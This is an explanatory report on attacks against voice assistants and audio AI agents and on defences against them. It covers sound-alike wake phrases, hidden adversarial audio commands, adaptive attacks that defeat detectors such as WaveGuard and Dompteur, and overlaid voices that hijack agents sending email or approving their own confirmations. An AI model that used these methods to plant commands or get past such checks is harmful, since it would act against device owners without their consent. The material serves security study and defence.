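In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. They played 13 samples of English audio, each 24 hours long, taken from television series, news programmes and collections of recorded speech. Light sensors on the devices logged each activation. The researchers played every sample twice, then replayed each suspicious passage ten times to confirm that it could wake the device.

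The table covers the seven devices that listened for English wake words. The last column counts activations in which someone on the recording said the wake word.

| Wake word | False activations in 312 hours | Hours of audio per false activation | Activations by the real wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 | 43 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 | 67 |
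| Echo | 43 | 7.3 | 9 |
| OK Google | 23 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 34.7 | 2 |

Of the 67 times somebody said "Amazon", 62 were on news programmes. Of those, 49 referred to the company and 13 to the rainforest, which was on fire that summer. Even if it misheard nothing, an Echo with this wake word would have woken about once every hour and a half of news.

Dubois and colleagues recorded false activations of Apple's HomePod at 51 points in 134 hours, 13 times the hourly rate that Schönherr and colleagues found. Much of the gap may come from how the two studies handled replays. Schönherr and colleagues dropped any passage that failed to wake the device again in ten tries, while Dubois and colleagues kept such passages, and most of their false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of plays. Differences in software, programmes and rooms could account for the rest.

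After a device woke, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all checked for the wake word again on their own servers, and the assistant ignored the request if that check failed. For most wake words, the server accepted roughly half of the false activations, but Microsoft's accepted only eight of nearly 200 for Cortana.

Schönherr and colleagues also gained access to the software of a first-generation Echo. It gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1 and woke if the score exceeded 0.57. While the device was playing music or handling a call, the threshold fell to 0.43. The lower threshold helps owners interrupt a song, but it also makes it easier for a station playing on the Echo to wake it.

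Comparable playback tests on current assistants are hard to find. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, which the researchers used to test a filter for false activations. Human reviewers labelled 1,309 of them, or 36 per cent, as unintentional. The paper doesn't give an hourly rate, and the share may not match everyday use, but it suggests that false activation was still a problem in 2026.

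### Phrases that wake a device without naming it

False activations could also help an attacker hide a command. Wang and colleagues found that the wake word itself is hard to hide, so an attacker might instead use an ordinary phrase that the device mistakes for it.

Schönherr and colleagues found a way to search for such phrases. They measured how far a word's pronunciation is from the wake word's:

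distance = ( *s* · *S* + *d* · *D* + *i* · *I* ) / *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of speech sounds substituted, deleted and inserted to turn one word into the other, and *N* is the total number of sounds. The weights *s*, *d* and *i* set how much each kind of change matters. In a refined version, the weights also depend on which sounds are involved, so swapping two similar vowels counts less than swapping a vowel for a consonant.

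The researchers had synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the devices and chose the weights that best predicted which words would wake them. These were 1.46 for substitutions, 1.30 for deletions and 0.24 for insertions. Of the 100 words that the refined measure ranked closest to "computer", 32 woke the Echo, compared with 17 when all changes counted equally.

They then applied the measure to transcripts of dinner parties. "Fresh parmesan" woke a device set to respond to "Amazon", and "all acts of" woke one set to respond to "Alexa". These phrases are less suspicious than the sound-alike words that Wang and colleagues made up, which woke Google's assistant every time and Bixby 70 per cent of the time. Schönherr and colleagues suggest combining accidental triggers with adversarial audio but didn't test the combination, which would also have to pass the check on the company's servers.

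### From audible words to hidden commands

The broadcasts show that one sentence on the air can reach devices in many homes at once. The number of potential targets has grown since 2017. *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds* (Coats, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey, and *Research* (Advanced Television, 2026) cites another survey that found a smart speaker or smart display in half of American homes with internet access.

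Suppose a song containing a hidden command plays aloud in 100,000 American homes, 35,000 of which have a smart speaker. If one in ten of those speakers is close enough to pick up the song and runs the targeted assistant, the command reaches 3,500 homes. If it works 1 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 35 of them. The one-in-ten and 1 per cent figures are guesses.

The incidents provide no evidence for even that 1 per cent, because every command in them was audible speech. The 2023 retest of *Devil's Whisper* found that such speech survives playback much better than a hidden perturbation. The broadcasts do show that assistants will act on commands from a radio or television, so an attacker who got a hidden perturbation to survive playback would not also have to get past a check that a live person is speaking.

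An attack that reaches many homes can also be easier to stop. When a wake word on live television sets off many Echos at once, Amazon can detect the sudden peak in activations and signal the devices to stop.

### Has anyone used adversarial audio in a crime?

None of these broadcasts was a criminal attack or contained a hidden command, so they can't show whether anyone has used adversarial audio maliciously. A lack of public reports wouldn't prove that no one has.

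The victim of an attack might not notice it. The device might light up or reply aloud, but television can wake some speakers every few hours, so owners could easily mistake an attack for another false activation. Few owners seem likely to check the stored recordings. Schönherr and colleagues cite a survey of 116 smart-speaker users in which almost half didn't know that such recordings existed. An owner who did play back the recording of an attack might still hear only a song.

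Public collections of incidents depend on somebody noticing each incident. The AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm involving AI, cites news articles for the San Diego case, such as Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017). An attack that no viewer complained about would not reach the database through news coverage.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence against occasional attacks on single homes, but better evidence against successful broadcasts to thousands. If each victim had one chance in a thousand of noticing an attack, recognising it as one and making it public, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of no report after 500 separate attacks (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). After 5,000, the chance would be below 1 per cent. A broadcast also leaves a recording that anyone can examine later, while a clip played once through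 a neighbour's wall may leave a copy only on the assistant company's servers.

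## Tests of defences against each route

The speech service, the device maker, the broadcaster and the owner can each act at a different point on an attack's path. A defence is practical only if whoever runs it has access to the sound or to the action that follows.

A detector also has to let ordinary commands through. Suppose a household gives its assistant 20 commands a day and the detector wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them. That is one wrongly refused command every five days, or 73 a year. If the household suffers one real attack in that year and the detector catches it, 73 of the 74 alarms will have been false.

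Test results also depend on whether the attacker knew about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows about it and computes a perturbation that fools both the defence and the recogniser. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier defence that transcribed the first part of a recording separately and checked that the result matched the start of the full transcript. Its inventors tested it against attackers with partial knowledge of how it worked. Other researchers then built the check into their attack and fooled the detector every time.

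### Accounts and query limits

A service that accepts files can require an account, cap the number of requests and look for patterns in them. Attacks that find adversarial audio by sending repeated queries are recognisable because most of their requests are slightly altered copies of earlier ones. The service could reduce each upload to a short summary and count the near-duplicates from each account.

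A service that monitors for near-duplicate queries could easily spot the 30,000 that OCCAM needs for one example. ALIF's 35 per clip would be hard to spot, and an attacker could spread them over several accounts. The service can't set the limit very low, because legitimate customers also send near-duplicates, for instance when an app retries a failed upload or a developer tests a product. These are inferences from how the attacks work, not results from a test of query monitoring.

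Query limits also don't stop an attacker who computes the clip on a published model, as in AudioHijack. The victim then uploads the finished file once, from a legitimate account. The request looks normal, so the service could detect the attack only by analysing the audio.

### Transcribing the audio twice

Yuan and colleagues tested two defences against their own CommanderSong attack. Both transcribe the incoming audio, change it slightly, transcribe it again and raise an alarm if the two transcripts differ. Ordinary speech is usually transcribed the same way after a small change, but an adversarial perturbation that only just works often fails.

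The first defence adds noise to the incoming audio. When the noise was 15 dB below the audio, the clips made for direct input almost always failed, and Kaldi still recognised ordinary commands. The clips made for playback kept working because Yuan and colleagues had included random noise in the search that produced them.

The second defence lowers the sampling rate. Cutting it to 70 per cent of the original, for example from 8,000 to 5,600 samples a second, which removes everything above 2,800 Hz, reduced the attack's success rate to 0 per cent for the file clips and 8 per cent for the playback clips. Kaldi recognised ordinary audio 91 per cent of the time at this setting, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent, or nearly two refused commands a day in the illustrative household.

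Yuan and colleagues tested only one command, "open the door", and did not design the clips to withstand lower sampling rates. An attacker could include downsampling in the search, as Yuan and colleagues did with noise.

WaveGuard turns the same idea into a general test and tries it against such an attacker. If *g* is the change made to the sound, it raises an alarm when

CER( *f*(*x*), *f*(*g*(*x*)) ) > *t*

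The character error rate (CER) is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The threshold *t* sets how much disagreement the detector allows.

Hussain and colleagues compared five versions of *g*. Three are simple: one lowers the sampling rate and then restores it, one rounds each sample to 6 bits, and one turns down the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. The Mel method keeps the energy in 80 frequency bands, discards the exact alignment of the waves, and estimates a new waveform from what remains. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond stretch as a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter.

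The WaveGuard tests used files made from 100 recordings and attacks that took no account of the defence. Depending on the method, the detector was right 95 to 100 per cent of the time for three targeted attacks, including one that Qin and colleagues had designed to withstand room echoes, and 83 to 92 per cent of the time for an untargeted attack. Untargeted attacks produce garbled text, which tends to stay closer to the original sentence than a planted command does, so the two transcripts that the detector compares differ less.

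For two of the targeted attacks, the detector caught nearly all the adversarial files and raised no false alarms in 100 recordings. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent.

### When the attacker knows about WaveGuard

To get past WaveGuard, both transcripts have to contain the attacker's text. Hussain and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective:

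minimise over *δ*:  *c* · ‖*δ*‖² + ℓ( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) + ℓ( *f*(*g*(*x* + *δ*)), *y* )

The last term measures how far the transformed audio is from producing the text *y*. A separate cap limits the change to any one sample. The researchers raised this cap for the Mel and LPC methods until the detector failed. They gave the attacker full knowledge of DeepSpeech and the defence, including the random noise that LPC would use.

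| Method | Average peak of the perturbation (full scale is 32,768) | Peak relative to the recording | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Frequency filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 50% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 86% |
| Mel | 500 | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| LPC | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72.5% |
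| Mel | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 84% |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 50% |
| Mel | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 50% |

An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The three simple methods failed against fairly faint perturbations, and filtering barely hindered the attacker. The Mel and LPC methods failed only when the perturbation's peak was 27 to 30 times that needed to attack undefended DeepSpeech. People would hear a perturbation of that size in a quiet recording.

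This helps against file attacks that rely on nearly silent perturbations, but it may help less against playback, where attacks such as CommanderSong already use loud ones.

The Mel method may also miss some attacks. It preserves roughly the features that KENKU and the garbled commands of 2019 rely on, so the transcripts from before and after it is applied could both contain the command. Hussain and colleagues did not test either attack.

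KENKU is also a problem for the multiversion defence of Zeng and colleagues, which sends the audio to several recognisers and compares their transcripts. The defence works only if an attack on one recogniser fails on the others, but KENKU's songs work on many recognisers.

WaveGuard requires a second transcription of every request. On an ordinary processor, the Mel method added 0.57 seconds per recording and LPC 0.78 seconds, compared with 2.54 seconds for DeepSpeech. A service can run the two transcriptions at the same time, but it still needs the computing power for both.

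### A recogniser that ignores inaudible sound

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, accept that attackers will always find some adversarial audio and try to make it audible. They retrained Kaldi on sound from which they had removed whatever people can't hear. For each moment *n* and frequency *k*, the system keeps the sound only if

*S*(*n*, *k*) > *H*(*n*, *k*) + *Φ*

Here *S* is the level of the sound and *H* is the level below which a listener would not notice it, allowing for louder sounds nearby in time and frequency. The margin *Φ*, in decibels, makes the filter stricter. A second filter discards everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

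The experiments confirmed that an ordinary recogniser uses sound that people can't hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave unmodified Kaldi audio with the inaudible parts filtered out, its word error rate rose from 5.90 to 8.74 per cent. The retrained system did about equally well on filtered and unfiltered audio.

They then attacked the system with full knowledge of its parameters and filters. They tried to plant "send secret financial report" in 50 recordings of about five seconds each, using four search settings and keeping the least noisy success for each recording. They measured noise with a version of perturbation SNR that averages the decibel values of 16-millisecond segments.

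| System | Successful files out of 50 | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, perturbation hidden from listeners | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Unmodified Kaldi, perturbation not hidden | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, *Φ* = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, *Φ* = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, *Φ* = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, *Φ* = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, *Φ* = 14 | 0 | – |

Removing only what people can't hear (*Φ* = 0) stopped none of the attacks. Stricter settings gave protection but also removed some audible sound. At *Φ* = 14, the word error rate on ordinary speech was 7.83 per cent, about two more errors per hundred words than with unmodified Kaldi. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, and Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that other recordings or a better attack might succeed.

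The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This is the difference between 8.7 dB for the hidden attack on Kaldi and −15.6 dB at *Φ* = 12, where only two files worked. The increase in noise is clear across the table, but two files are too few for a precise average.

In a listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of adversarial clips alongside the original recordings. They rated the clips made to attack Dompteur clearly lower than those made to attack Kaldi, so people can hear the difference when they compare clips side by side. Someone half-listening to a radio might still dismiss the lower quality as radio noise.

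Only a company that trains its own recogniser could adopt Dompteur, but it would then protect the recogniser whichever route the sound took. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested it with audio files, and they expect attacks played through the air to need even more noise.

### Defending audio language models

Comparing transcripts is harder with an audio language model, because it may not produce a transcript and may word its answer differently each time. A developer could instead compare the tools the model tries to call, but differences between those calls might come from the model's normal variation.

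Developers can also add written instructions that tell the model how to treat suspicious audio. Liu and colleagues tested two such defences on Qwen3-Omni-Flash against their 2026 attack, which plays a second instruction over the user's voice. Both defences only partly reduced the attack's success. Liu and colleagues point out that such instructions act after the model has taken in the mixed voices. In the 2025 tests on Qwen2-Audio, an instruction to ignore background noise had no effect.

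Confirmation was more effective in the AudioHijack tests, where many attacks failed because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user before sending an email. But the model determined when to ask. A developer could instead require confirmation in the software that sends the email, so that an instruction hidden in the audio couldn't make the model skip it.

### Telling a loudspeaker from a person

Most attacks on microphones come from an electronic device, whereas most legitimate commands come from a person. Gong (2018), in *Protecting Voice Controlled Systems Using Sound Source Identification Based on Acoustic Cues*, tried to distinguish the two by sound alone. A mouth and a loudspeaker spread sound in different directions, and playback equipment often weakens low frequencies.

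The detector examined only the word "Alexa", since an Echo's wake word comes at the start of a request. It measured 74 acoustic features every 10 milliseconds, took the maximum, minimum and average of each over the whole word, and passed the resulting 222 numbers to a classifier.

Gong recorded the word from 22 positions in a meeting room and the room next door. Of the 296 recordings, 100 were of live speech and the rest were of playback from a portable loudspeaker, an iPod and a pair of headphones. The classifier's F1 score was 0.94 for playback and 0.90 for live speech. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. If these two shares were equal for live speech, the detector would reject about one live command in ten, or two a day in the illustrative household.

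The training and test recordings came from the same rooms and the same three devices, and Gong acknowledges that the classifier may not generalise to other rooms or devices. The classifier also confused human speech with playback from the iPod and headphones more often than with playback from the loudspeaker, so an attacker's choice of equipment could affect detection.

Other defences that Gong describes use extra equipment. One checks a command against vibrations measured by a device the user wears. Another uses a magnetic sensor to detect the magnet in a loudspeaker, but it works only within 10 centimetres. A third uses Wi-Fi signals to detect movement indoors and accepts a command only if someone is moving. This could stop an attacker who waits outside until a house is empty, but not a radio broadcast that plays while someone is moving around indoors. It would also reject commands from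 an owner who is sitting still.

### Detecting played attacks on speaker verification

Some attacks played through loudspeakers try to make a speaker-verification system accept one person as another. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues released AdvSV 2.0, a dataset for testing defences against these attacks. It contains about 630,000 adversarial samples, totalling 800 hours. The team played most of them through one of three loudspeakers and recorded them on one of three phones, placed 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio.

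To help the attacks survive playback, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the loudspeakers and phones. Using the network to compute the perturbations raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least a third of the attacks worked after playback.

Their detector learns only from genuine speech, so it doesn't need examples of every possible attack. It converts each recording into a list of numbers, *z*, which it treats as a point in space, and finds a small sphere that contains most of the points:

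minimise over *R* and *c*:  *R*² + (1/*N*) · Σ max( 0, ‖*z*ᵢ − *c*‖² − *R*² )

*R* is the sphere's radius, *c* its centre and *N* the number of recordings. The detector rejects any new recording that falls outside the sphere. The full version uses features from several layers of a speech network and adjusts for differences between sources of genuine speech, such as audiobooks and YouTube videos.

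The detector had an equal error rate of 11.2 per cent, meaning that when it is set so that both error rates match, it misses 11.2 per cent of attacks and wrongly refuses the same share of genuine recordings. In the illustrative household, that would mean more than two wrong refusals a day. Making the detector more lenient would reduce the refusals but let more attacks through. The attacks in the dataset target the verification systems and were not designed to evade the detector, so an attacker who adapted to it would probably do better.

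### Separating overlapping voices

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack, a detector that looks for a second voice. It can let a user speak through a device and still catch someone who interrupts. It doesn't need a recording of the owner's voice in advance, so it suits a device that several people share.

The defence splits the incoming sound into a main voice and a fainter second track. It blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough to matter, comes from a different speaker, and contains meaningful words.

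The table shows the average success rate of each attack on 11 agents, before and after adding the defence.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic (*DolphinAttack*) | 82% | 34% |
| Pulse | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| High frequency | 71% | 2% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Noise texture | 49% | 6% |
| Speeded-up speech | 42% | 20% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33% | 2% |
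| Inverted spectrum | 8% | 1% |
| Whisper | 6% | 1% |

Across the ten attacks, the average success rate fell from 49 to 14 per cent. Liu and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 96 per cent at best. They also write that the defence detects the ultrasonic attack especially well, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where that attack still succeeds 34 per cent of the time. If the defence blocks every attack it detects, it can detect at most 66 per cent of these attacks, unless the two tests used different clips or settings.

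The defence raised more false alarms when more people were talking in the background. It was tested on 200 harmless requests mixed with each kind of noise. It wrongly blocked none with station noise, one with street traffic, two with bus noise and three with park noise, but 28 (14 per cent) with cafeteria noise and 70 (35 per cent) with noise from an office meeting. At that last rate, a person who gave 20 commands a day would have about seven refused. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, but acknowledge that this is still a drawback.

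According to the paper, the defence is also less reliable if the attacker replays the user's own voice or clones it well. Because the defence looks for two voices at once, it would probably accept a command that a radio plays while nobody is speaking.

### Which defences would refuse harmless playback

Gong's detector is designed to refuse all playback, so it would also refuse a person who speaks through a text-to-speech aid or an owner who uses a recorded command to start a routine. Wang and colleagues' detector might do the same if none of its examples of genuine speech were played through a loudspeaker. The overlapping-voice defence would normally accept a recording played on its own, but it could refuse a request made while people were talking on a television in the background.

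WaveGuard and Dompteur do not check where a sound came from. They would accept speech from a text-to-speech aid, but also a plainly spoken command in an advertisement. A device maker that wants to stop both adversarial songs and spoken commands in advertisements therefore needs more than one defence.

### Stopping a broadcast

Amazon checks for broadcasts by comparing incoming sound with audio fingerprints of known advertisements and by looking for the same sound arriving from many homes at once.

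An audio fingerprint is a compact summary that two recordings of the same sound should share, even if they were made in different rooms. A typical method divides the sound into short frames and frequency bands, then records a one or a zero for each band depending on whether its energy is rising or falling relative to its neighbours. Two recordings of the same advertisement agree on many more of these digits than the half or so that unrelated recordings share by chance, despite echoes and poor loudspeakers.

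Fingerprinting an advertisement can work from the first broadcast, but only if Amazon has the audio beforehand. That is easy for Amazon's own advertisements and harder for an unannounced one like Burger King's. The check can fail even when Amazon has the audio, as the British cat-food order suggests.

The second check works without an advance copy. When an Echo wakes, it sends sound to Amazon's servers, which can compare the sound's fingerprint with those from other Echos. If many match within a short time, the source is probably a broadcast, and Amazon can tell the devices to ignore it. The first few Echos to wake may respond before there are enough matches.

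This check counts only the devices that wake, so it is more effective against attacks that wake more devices. Suppose an altered song reaches 3,500 suitable speakers and Amazon acts after ten matches. If the song wakes 1 per cent of them, Amazon receives 35 copies and could stop up to 25 of the commands. If it wakes 0.1 per cent, Amazon receives three or four copies, too few for it to act.

The check cannot catch a transmission aimed at one home, a call to one victim or a Bluetooth connection to one Echo, because Amazon receives only one copy of the audio and has nothing to match it with. A malicious internet-radio station could also try to avoid a match by sending different audio to each listener. Amazon's fixes for commands that an Echo plays to itself would not help against a clip from a separate radio.

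Unlike Amazon, broadcasters have the audio before anyone hears it, so a station could compare a song with the publisher's copy and detect even a faint perturbation. This would be much harder with a live interview or a caller.

### Limiting what a voice can do

The remaining defences apply to all three routes. They concern who is speaking, whether the user agrees, and how much harm a command could do.

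Gong tested all three on an Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini in 2018. Headphones 50 centimetres away played a synthetic female voice that asked to buy a laptop, then said "yes" twice. Alexa ordered one for $350. Google Home refused because it did not allow purchases above $100, but it accepted a similar request for $15 of paper towels.

Gong then had both devices learn the male user's voice. Alexa still accepted the female voice. Google Home refused it, but placed an order when Gong played a recording of the user. Gong notes that both companies offered voice learning for personalisation, not security. In the 2023 retest, voices cloned from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby, so a voice check can stop an attacker who has little of the owner's speech. The 2025 attacks on speaker verification show that a voice check is not enough by itself.

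Spoken confirmation did not stop Gong's plainly spoken requests. It should be a greater obstacle to adversarial audio, since the attacker has to get two hidden phrases recognised, a command and a "yes". At one metre, KENKU's commands succeeded 13 per cent of the time. If a hidden "yes" were equally likely to succeed and the two were independent, both would succeed 1.7 per cent of the time.

Confirmation on a screen is stronger because sound can't press a button, though some agents can. If the agent on the Doubao AI Smartphone could tap the confirmation button, an attacker who hijacked it could make it approve its own request. The phone would need a confirmation step that the agent can't complete, such as a fingerprint check.

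A limit on what a voice command may authorise, such as Google's $100 cap, doesn't depend on detecting an attack. An adaptive attacker therefore gains nothing by studying it, and it works equally well against audio delivered by file, loudspeaker or radio. However, the limit also applies to the owner. A rule that voice alone can't unlock the front door blocks every hidden command to unlock it, but also prevents the owner from unlocking it by voice when their hands are full.
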